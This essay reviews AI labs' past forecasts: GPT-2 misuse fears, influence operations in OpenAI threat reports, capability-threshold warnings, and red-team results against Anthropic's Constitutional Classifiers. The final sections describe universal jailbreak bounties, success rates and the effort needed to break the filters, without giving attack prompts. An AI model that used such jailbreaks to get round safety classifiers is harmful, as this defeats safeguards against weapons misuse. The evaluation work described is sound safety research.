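The Middlebury team found a partial way around this. An existing detector, GROVER, missed most of the text from their extremist models but rarely flagged human writing, so if it flagged even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, an investigator would have good reason to look closer.

### How long the delay lasted in practice

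OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months, but by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student at the Technical University of Munich decided against publishing a copy after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that others could replicate the model. So the delay kept models of this kind from the public for about six months.

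Clark suspects that the delay encouraged some of this work because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong, and that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published the model right away. This is hard to test. A longer delay would have failed anyway, because training became much cheaper. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and calculates that by 2024 it would have cost about $250.

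When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had been watching public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but nobody seemed to be writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted much of the early interest, which had faded by mid-May. They also thought the people discussing misuse had little technical understanding.

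This is good evidence about amateurs, who tend to plan in public, but much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals. Solaiman and colleagues considered highly skilled, well-funded groups the most likely to have both the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

### Wrong, early or prevented

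The quiet nine months have three possible explanations. OpenAI's fear may have been wrong, it may have been premature, or the delay may have worked. Each leads to different expectations for the period after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. The table splits the third explanation in two, because a delay can keep a model from bad actors or give everyone else time to prepare.

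| Explanation | Expected misuse of GPT-2 after full release | Expected misuse of later models |
|---|---|---|
| The fear was wrong | Little | Little, even as models improve |
| The fear was early | Little | Grows as models become better and easier to use |
| The delay kept GPT-2 from bad actors | Rises soon after November 2019 | Grows wherever access is open |
| The delay gave people time to prepare | Little | Depends on whether defences keep up |

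The August release had already partly tested whether lack of access was preventing misuse. Anyone could now use a version whose articles readers found nearly as credible as the full model's, yet OpenAI reported no instances of misuse by November. If only lack of access had been stopping people, some should have started misusing the model that autumn, though three months is a short time for someone to build an operation and for others to discover it.

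The possibility that preparation helped is harder to rule out. The detectors weren't accurate enough to rely on, but readers may have become more wary, and the larger platforms may have planned better.

In 2024, Clark concluded that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with significantly better systems that came out much later, and with less serious effects than the team had expected. His account best fits the view that OpenAI's fears were premature. It is one insider's overview, though, rather than a systematic search. Some misuse of GPT-2 could also have gone unnoticed, because nobody can see what people do with a model on their own computers.

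Clark says the team made this error because it had asked "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology". Few bad actors had OpenAI's skills or budget. Large-scale misuse didn't happen until there were tools that anyone could operate. The list also didn't include what Clark considered the most disruptive use so far, which was people filling the web with low-grade text to make money. OpenAI's staff probably made this mistake more easily because they knew how much an expert could get out of GPT-2.

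OpenAI's predictions improved once it had some evidence. In November 2019 it expected misuse to become more likely as models grew more reliable and coherent, which is what happened. Solaiman and colleagues also noted that GPT-2 still needed close supervision to write convincing text. They thought this would eventually lead someone to build a public interface for producing text at scale, which unskilled people could misuse, though they couldn't say when. OpenAI began opening such an interface seven months later.

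### Was the caution a mistake?

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, describes the GPT-2 decision as a case of "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. According to the post, the company was practising for a sudden leap to human-level AI, but now expects gradual progress and prefers to learn from each release.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. According to Nolan, he said that the decision did not depend on expecting a sudden leap, and that OpenAI released the model in steps and shared what it learned, much as it says it does now. Brundage also objected that under the approach in the 2025 post, concerns count as alarmist unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

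The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI cited ordinary misuse, such as fake news and spam, and never mentioned a sudden leap. But it also described the decision as an early trial of publication rules that the field would eventually need.

The caution could have been sensible even if the fear was wrong. A nine-month delay slows researchers somewhat, and a lab might reasonably accept that to avoid a 5% chance of serious harm, even though 19 times out of 20 the harm would not have happened anyway. The case for the delay is weaker if Clark is right that it provoked more copies. On the available evidence, the fear was wrong about GPT-2 itself, though it was right if read more charitably as a claim about what people would do with language models in general.

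### What people did with GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers use GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, through an API. OpenAI could monitor misuse far better than it could with GPT-2, because every request passed through its systems.

OpenAI had prepared mainly for people to misuse its language models for political disinformation and, with its code-writing model Codex, for malware. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common.

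OpenAI's 2019 list of feared misuses included spam, so the medical advertisements were only partly a surprise. Its larger mistake was misjudging how common each misuse would be relative to the others. It had ranked political manipulation first, perhaps because its staff and the experts it consulted had studied that most.

Wrong predictions about misuse can waste effort on ineffective safeguards. OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because past influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study with longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules. The company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading material could be the bigger danger.

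The finding about disinformation may partly reflect OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI reviewed customers' planned uses, limited how much text they could generate, and watched for political content, so a propagandist who knew this had reason to go elsewhere or stay hidden. OpenAI also published no breakdown of the hundreds of cases, so readers can't tell how rare disinformation was. The report is better evidence that OpenAI overlooked some kinds of misuse than that it had exaggerated the risk of disinformation.

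OpenAI also misjudged how it would use GPT-3. It wrote in 2022 that it had first thought of the model as something for internal research rather than a product, and so had filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have otherwise.

### How many people would use ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview". Before the launch, some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to one employee cited in *The Atlantic* (quoted in Willison, 2023). An account on techyes (2024) describes a pre-launch poll on the company's Slack in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. When somebody suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic.

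The accounts differ on the highest guess, possibly because they describe different polls or because the suggestion of a million was never a formal entry. In all of them, most of the staff who guessed expected far too few users. OpenAI's leaders announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users within five days. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* notes that this figure comes from a tweet by an executive with a product to promote, but finds no strong reason to doubt it.

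If the tweet was right, the typical guess was too low by a factor of 20 to 100. Even someone who guessed 30,000 and allowed for a tenfold error either way would have had an upper limit of 300,000, which was still too low. Nick Turley, who worked on the launch, later said he wouldn't have released ChatGPT just before a holiday week if he had known how big it would be.

Inside information didn't help much here. The staff knew how good the model was, but the number of users depended on how much a free, simple chat window would appeal to people who had never tried a language model. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers had said that easy interfaces would let unskilled people misuse these systems. Most of the staff who guessed seem not to have considered that an easy interface would also bring in ordinary users. There is no comparable set of outside guesses, so we don't know whether outsiders would have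 done better.

An error of this size affects safety as well as server capacity. Suppose one user in 10,000 tries to do something seriously harmful. A lab that expects 50,000 users will prepare for five such people, but a million users would include 100. The team spent much of the two weeks before launch testing ChatGPT for safety problems because many of its vulnerabilities were still unexplored.

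### What OpenAI's threat reports have found

OpenAI has published reports on malicious use of its models since early 2024. One of them, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes ten cases, including a probable job scam from Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and covert influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. This report and those from 2026 make it possible to check the four fears from 2019.

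| Fear in 2019 | Later example | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | An Iranian operation that used ChatGPT placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines | Yes |
| Impersonating others online | Operators in China posed as American workers, students and mothers | Yes |
| Abusive or faked social media posts | The same operators asked for comments insulting Chinese dissidents | Yes, though ChatGPT refused some requests |
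| Spam and phishing | Scammers in Cambodia used ChatGPT for romance, investment and fake police frauds | Yes |

The Iranian case comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), and the Cambodian one from TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The two Chinese examples are in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

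People have therefore done everything on the list, but how much harm they have caused is less clear. OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that posted it. In June 2026 it put the Chinese activity in Category One, the lowest, because the posts stayed on one platform and mostly got little or no response. The operators had used ChatGPT much as people had feared in 2019, asking it for large batches of short, colloquial comments and posting them from fake accounts. Their preference for short posts also fits OpenAI's revised view from 2022.

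In October 2026 OpenAI reported its first Category Five operation, run from Russia and aimed mainly at Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Dark Clark". The operators ran a fake research centre and recruited local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by the local staff (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). According to Bot Mutiny, the operators mainly used the model to write reports to their superiors.

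The operation that spread furthest relied heavily on human writers, while the ones that mass-produced comments with AI went almost unnoticed. These few cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the supply of text was never the main obstacle to propaganda. An operator also needs an audience that trusts the source, and a fake institute with real employees wins trust better than many new accounts do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, describes a similar tactic in August, when Russian accounts promoted a think tank whose listed researchers said they had no real connection to it.

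Language models may help criminals most directly with fraud. A scammer needs to convince only one person at a time, and bad English used to be a common giveaway. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

OpenAI now gives less priority to the misuse it first feared. When it revised its safety framework in April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The framework still covers biological and cyber threats. One Category Five operation in the following 20 months doesn't show that the change was wrong, since an operation can reach a large audience without doing catastrophic damage.

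### Misuse that nobody records

OpenAI can report only the misuse it detects, and those cases are probably not typical. Some operators revealed their own activities. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports that revealed a much larger effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The operators of Dark Clark also used ChatGPT for their internal reports, which more careful people would have kept off an American company's servers.

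Internal reports are a questionable source on impact, too, because operators have every reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors.

OpenAI also can't observe much of the misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that operators may use different AI models for different stages of their work, so each lab sees only part of it. The June report adds that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models, which operators can run on their own machines, where no lab has records of their use.

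A lab may report more cases only because it is detecting a larger share of them. If 200 operations use a model every year and the lab catches 20% of them in one year and 40% in the next, reported cases will rise from 40 to 80 with no change in misuse. If operators move to open-weight models, reported cases could fall while misuse grows. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. The June report covers two campaigns that had almost no effect but attacked data centres and OpenAI itself, subjects in which the company has a commercial interest.

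Outsiders could estimate the number of missing cases by comparing two companies' lists. Suppose OpenAI finds 40 operations in a year, a social media company finds 50, and ten are on both lists. OpenAI has then caught a fifth of the social media company's cases, which suggests that its 40 cases are also about a fifth of the total, or roughly 200 operations. The method requires the two companies to find cases independently. Labs and platforms share tips, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

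## Warnings that a model would soon cross a danger threshold

OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 included no date or test, which is partly why people still disagree about whether it was right. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have had safety policies that define levels of dangerous ability in advance. Both companies have warned that an upcoming model might reach one of these levels, and several times they have then announced that a model had reached it or might have.

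### How a threshold makes a warning testable

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab's policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework about three months later. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei describes the approach as an "if-then structure" in which the lab imposes certain safety and security requirements if a model passes a certain level of capability. Anthropic modeled its numbered levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for viruses. In 2024, Amodei put a chess computer at level one and the chatbots of the time at level two.

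| Threshold | Named ability | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, level three | Makes people outside governments more capable of causing mass harm, for example with biological weapons | Stronger filters, and security against theft of the model |
| OpenAI, High in biology | Gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats | No release until safeguards are sufficient |
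| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Breaks into well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or helps with complex, stealthy intrusions | No release until safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | Stronger safeguards during development as well as before release |

Both policies also cover AI that speeds up AI research.

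Warnings about harm are hard to check because a good warning can prevent the harm. Warnings about thresholds partly avoid this problem, since a lab can test whether a model has a dangerous ability without waiting for an attack. OpenAI, for example, tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it has trained not to refuse requests, to see what the models could do without one of their main safeguards.

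The definitions still leave a lot to judgment, especially where they use words like "meaningful". In April 2024 Amodei said Anthropic might eventually define level three as a model that raised the risk of biological attack by about 20%. Such attacks are too rare for anyone to observe a change of that size, so the lab would have to rely on experts' estimates.

### Amodei's forecasts for biology

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could fill in some of the harder steps in using biology to cause harm, but only "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He saw "a substantial risk" that the systems he expected in two to three years would be able to fill in all the missing steps if companies did not put guardrails in place. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25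 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a spoken version of this warning without the condition about guardrails.

The warning relied on a six-month study with biosecurity experts, which Amodei described only in outline, and on the general pace of AI progress. He said the power of an AI system depends roughly on three things multiplied together:

- the number of chips used to train it, which was growing two to five times a year
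- the speed of the chips, which was doubling every one to two years
- the efficiency of the algorithms, which was doubling every year

Together these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or from 32 times over two years to 8,000 times over three. Growth on this scale made it likely that models would get much better at biology, but no one could infer from it when they would master a particular step.

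Nine months later, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Amodei to guess when Anthropic would reach its next two levels. In *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Amodei said level three "could easily happen this year or next year" and level four "could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028". He said that current models gave people only a small advantage over a Google search, and that there was no "direct hard evidence" for the biological risk he had described to the Senate. In November 2024, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he would not be surprised at all if Anthropic reached level three in 2025, but that the timing was "hotly debated within the company".

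Anthropic activated its level-three protections on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). They applied to Claude Opus 4, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at level two. This was 13 months after the Klein interview and well within the period Amodei had forecast. If "could easily" meant a 60% chance, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16.

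That score treats activating the protections as reaching the level. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed the model didn't. The activation shows only that Amodei correctly predicted when his company would start treating a model as dangerous.

Amodei's Senate testimony described a more capable model than level three requires. A model could reach level three by giving novices some help, even if it couldn't fill in all the missing steps of a large-scale attack. No public evidence had confirmed his warning, read literally, by July 2026, the latest date it gave. On a more charitable reading, he was right that biological misuse would become a practical concern for labs in about two years.

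The forecast for level four is unresolved, since its window runs to the end of 2028. It may never be possible to score it properly, because Anthropic had not finished defining level four when Amodei gave the dates. He described it to Klein as AI that could greatly strengthen a hostile state, or that was close to being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic has since changed the wording of its thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that by August 2026 the threshold for new biological weapons covered only AI that could substitute for scarce human experts.

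### OpenAI's warnings about biology

OpenAI's warnings came much closer to the event. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) described the company's models as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The o3 system card repeated this in April and added that OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach it.

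The next month OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI said in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that recent improvements might each look minor but together could push a model over the threshold.

### What the tests showed about novices

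OpenAI's definition of High depends on what a novice could do with the model's help, but most of the company's tests measured how well the model could answer questions by itself.

ChatGPT agent beat most scientists with doctorates on questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. It was no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting. Even GPT-4o, from 2024, had scored above the human average on the virology test, so that test was of little use for deciding when a model had become dangerous.

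SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required extensive searching of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. On tasks that did not depend on searching, it did about as well as o3.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help users substantially, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment. The experts also found errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. They were most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

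This partly supports treating the model as High, but it does not show that the model had crossed the threshold. The help seemed greatest for people with more training than the novices in OpenAI's definition. In addition, the experts were estimating how novices would do, and none of the biology evaluations OpenAI listed had novices do laboratory work.

A more direct test would have novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, randomly assigning them to work with or without the model. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was investing in studies of this kind. They would need many participants to be conclusive. If 5% of unaided novices can complete a difficult procedure and AI help doubles this to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with 50 people in each group could easily miss it, so finding no clear effect would not show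 that the model was safe.

A lab that waited for definitive evidence might therefore wait through several generations of models. OpenAI's wording was still cautious in 2026, when the company said it was "treating" GPT-5.5 and the specialised model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology.

### Cybersecurity

Labs can test a model's hacking ability more directly than its ability to help with biological weapons, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into deliberately vulnerable software and find hidden text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) reports that scores on these exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company said it was planning "as though each new model could reach" its High threshold.

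Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) presented this precaution as a prediction that upcoming models were likely to pose a high risk. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* records that the company's next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not reach High. This result counts slightly against the prediction Axios reported, but not against what OpenAI wrote.

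On 5 February 2026, eight weeks after the warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI again said it had no "definitive evidence", this time that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Altman wrote on X, without that caveat, that the model was "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

The next threshold was Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" critical abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It based this on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. The announcement was more an estimate of Astra's current abilities than a forecast, since the model already existed.

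After more tests, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it believed Astra did meet the Critical threshold. This is much better evidence than the "treated as High" announcements, because OpenAI claimed that the model had the ability.

There is also some evidence about Astra from outside the lab's tests, though nothing comparable supports the biology announcements. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, and that Astra was not involved but was more capable. The break-in shows that a weaker OpenAI model had helped break into a real company, but it doesn't show that Astra could attack many well-protected systems on its own.

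### How much credit the labs deserve

As with OpenAI's prediction about its research intern, the lab that makes the prediction also announces the result, so it could make its warning come true by declaring that the model has crossed the threshold. The lab might benefit from doing so, because calling a model dangerous also suggests that it is powerful.

The labs have not declared every new model dangerous, though. OpenAI judged o3 to be below High in all three of its categories, and Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need level-three protections. The announcements also disrupt the labs' own work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. A company would probably not do this just to make an earlier warning look good.

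The more serious problem is that a lab can usually announce that it "cannot rule out" an ability well before it thinks the ability is likely. Suppose a lab releases a new model every four months, and thinks that four models in a row have a 5%, 15%, 40% and 80% chance of being able to do something dangerous. If it adds safeguards whenever the chance is above 10%, it will announce them with the second model, eight months before it releases a model that it thinks probably has the ability. A forecast of that announcement would be right, but a forecast that the second model would have the ability would have only a 15% chance of being right.

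Easy tests make the announcement come even earlier. If every recent model passes a lab's tests, the lab can't use those tests to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, even if the models would give little help to a real attacker.

The labs can reply that their policies are meant to work this way. Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, and allows it to add them earlier as a precaution. Amodei told Fridman that the policy needs a buffer so that the lab doesn't miss the danger, but that it is "dangerous to cry wolf" about plainly harmless models. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it would not be acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

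This is a good defence of the decisions, since caution can be sensible even when the danger is fairly unlikely. But it also makes the announcements weak evidence of how well labs predict their models' abilities. A lab that correctly predicts that it will take precautions shows that it understands its policy and roughly how its tests are going.

Labs can also change the thresholds. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra came close to Critical. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, a lab will change the rule or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects labs to take precautions with a model that is obviously risky but falls outside the wording of their rules. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made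 good decisions about releases so far. If he is right about how they use thresholds, their announcements reflect their overall judgment of danger more than the fixed tests in their policies.

### Lead times

| Warning | Date | Announcement that followed | Lead time | Basis for the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: risk that AI fills in all missing steps of a biological attack in two to three years | July 2023 | Level three for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 22 months | Precaution |
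| Amodei: level three this year or next | April 2024 | Same | 13 months | Precaution |
| Amodei: level three would be no surprise next year | November 2024 | Same | 6 months | Precaution |
| Anthropic: near-future models might need level three | February 2025 | Same | 3 months | Precaution |
| OpenAI: models "on the cusp" of High in biology | February 2025 | ChatGPT agent treated as High, July 2025 | 5 months | Precaution |
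| OpenAI: High in biology "in the near future" | April 2025 | Same | 3 months | Precaution |
| OpenAI: upcoming models will reach High in biology | June 2025 | Same | 1 month | Precaution |
| OpenAI: any new model could reach High in cybersecurity | December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, February 2026 | 2 months | Precaution |
| OpenAI: cannot rule out Critical in Astra | August 2026 | Astra judged to meet Critical, September 2026 | 25 days | Positive finding |
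| Amodei: level four between 2025 and 2028 | April 2024 | Open | | |

The nine warnings listed above the open forecast led to only four announcements, so they don't count as nine separate successes. Only the last announcement was a finding that a model had the ability.

When labs gave warnings a few months ahead, they probably already had test results to base them on. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities both during and after training. In June 2025, it said that upcoming models would reach High. It released ChatGPT agent a month later, and may well have already tested a version of it when it gave the warning. Privileged access to such results is a real advantage, but warnings based on them are closer to early disclosure than to forecasting.

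The short-range warnings were also the hardest to prove wrong, because they had no deadlines. If ChatGPT agent had fallen clearly short of High, OpenAI could have kept expecting a model to cross the threshold "in the near future". Amodei's forecasts from 2023 and 2024 were vague about probability, but they gave dates.

A few months' notice is useful to a lab. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the stronger safeguards before it had a model that might need them. Governments usually need much longer to pass a law or tighten controls on dangerous materials. Only Amodei's Senate testimony gave them nearly two years' notice. It relied largely on trends in chips and algorithms that outsiders could also follow.

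## How well safeguards held against what labs expected of them

Anthropic activated protections that included a set of filters in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons. Its researchers had published claims about filters of this kind a few months earlier, and many people have attacked such filters since.

Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer anyway. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on a whole class of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. A novice would need detailed, reliable help with nearly all of them and couldn't tell when an answer was wrong.

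### How the filters work

Two extra language models, called classifiers, screen each conversation. The input classifier checks the user's request and can block it before the main model answers. The output classifier checks the answer as the main model produces it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a set level. The output classifier may therefore catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent enough to pass the input classifier.

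Both classifiers learn from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic's example allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Researchers use a model without refusal training to write large numbers of examples of allowed and blocked content. They translate and rephrase the examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results. They also include ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers don't learn to block every mention of chemistry. If a new threat appears, the lab can add a rule, generate more examples and retrain.

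The lab chooses how strict to make its filters. Stricter filters block more attacks but also more legitimate questions from students and chemists.

### The claims of early 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

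Nine reports had answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. At full detail, no single report had answers to more than five, though the most successful tester reached six by combining several attacks. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions, so a lenient judge might have counted one or two of the nine reports as universal jailbreaks.

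The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with rules about chemical weapons. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded against Claude with the new filters. The filters raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

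These results came from two different systems. People had spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, while the practical version had only been through automated tests. Sharma and colleagues say so clearly, but a hurried reader could easily think the practical version had withstood those 3,000 hours of attacks.

VentureBeat's headline claimed that the method "blocks 95% of jailbreaks". That is accurate for the automated tests, but it is a poor guide to how the method would fare against a person who keeps trying. If each of 20 different attempts had an independent 4.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. The Decoder (2025) was more careful, reporting that the researchers did not consider the system foolproof.

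Willison (2025) criticised the test, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues partly answer this with a simple model, which they call illustrative. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a process, the chance of getting detailed answers about all ten steps is only about 0.6%. The model fits novices best, since someone with a chemistry degree might need help with only two of the steps, and would get it for both 36% of the time.

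### A week of public attacks

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method for several questions. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

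Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate users who kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses it found. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could take longer than a week and would have no reason to report a success.

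Before the challenge, Anthropic had written that the filters "may not prevent every universal jailbreak", but that finding one would take far more effort than without them. This claim held up. Participants found a universal jailbreak within a week, and the hours they spent are consistent with the extra effort Anthropic predicted. The earlier result of "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" did not mean that the filters were unbreakable.

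### What a failed search can prove

An unsuccessful search for jailbreaks does put a limit on how easy they are to find. Suppose each independent try has the same chance p of success. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 failed tries, for example, the limit is about 3%.

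If each of the prototype's 183 active testers counts as one try, the limit is 3/183, or 1.6% per person. At that rate, the 339 people in the public challenge would find between five and six universal jailbreaks on average. They found one, plus the borderline case, which is consistent with the earlier result. If one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 will find none 58% of the time. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions.

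The limit applies only to attackers who resemble the testers and make a similar effort, not to those with better tools, more time or a stronger motive. The limit also holds only if the attempts are independent. If 50 testers all use the same idea, the lab learns little more than it would from one.

### Later versions

Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested three newer designs and their own version of the earlier one, again using eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, producing answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The last column counts attacks that worked on all eight.

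| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Filter that reads each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme, but outside experts found some |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks in the earlier design. That would deter most casual users, but it is less than a working week. The attacks can also make the model less useful. Of two that the researchers examined, one reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and the other reduced it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could probably develop others that reduce accuracy less.

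Nobody in the bounty programme for the two-stage version found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, which would put the upper limit on the success rate at about one in 190,000. Expert testers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Even if that limit was right for the bounty hunters, it did not apply to these experts.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, so the upper limit on an attacker's chance of success is about 0.17% per hour. At that rate, an attacker would have a 58% chance of succeeding within 500 hours. The true chance may be far lower, but these tests can't rule out 58%, even for attackers no better than the testers.

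The results also don't show with much confidence that the final version is harder to break than the earlier design. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues call these the strongest results of any system they evaluated. The final version did have the best rates, but it was also tested with the fewest attempts.

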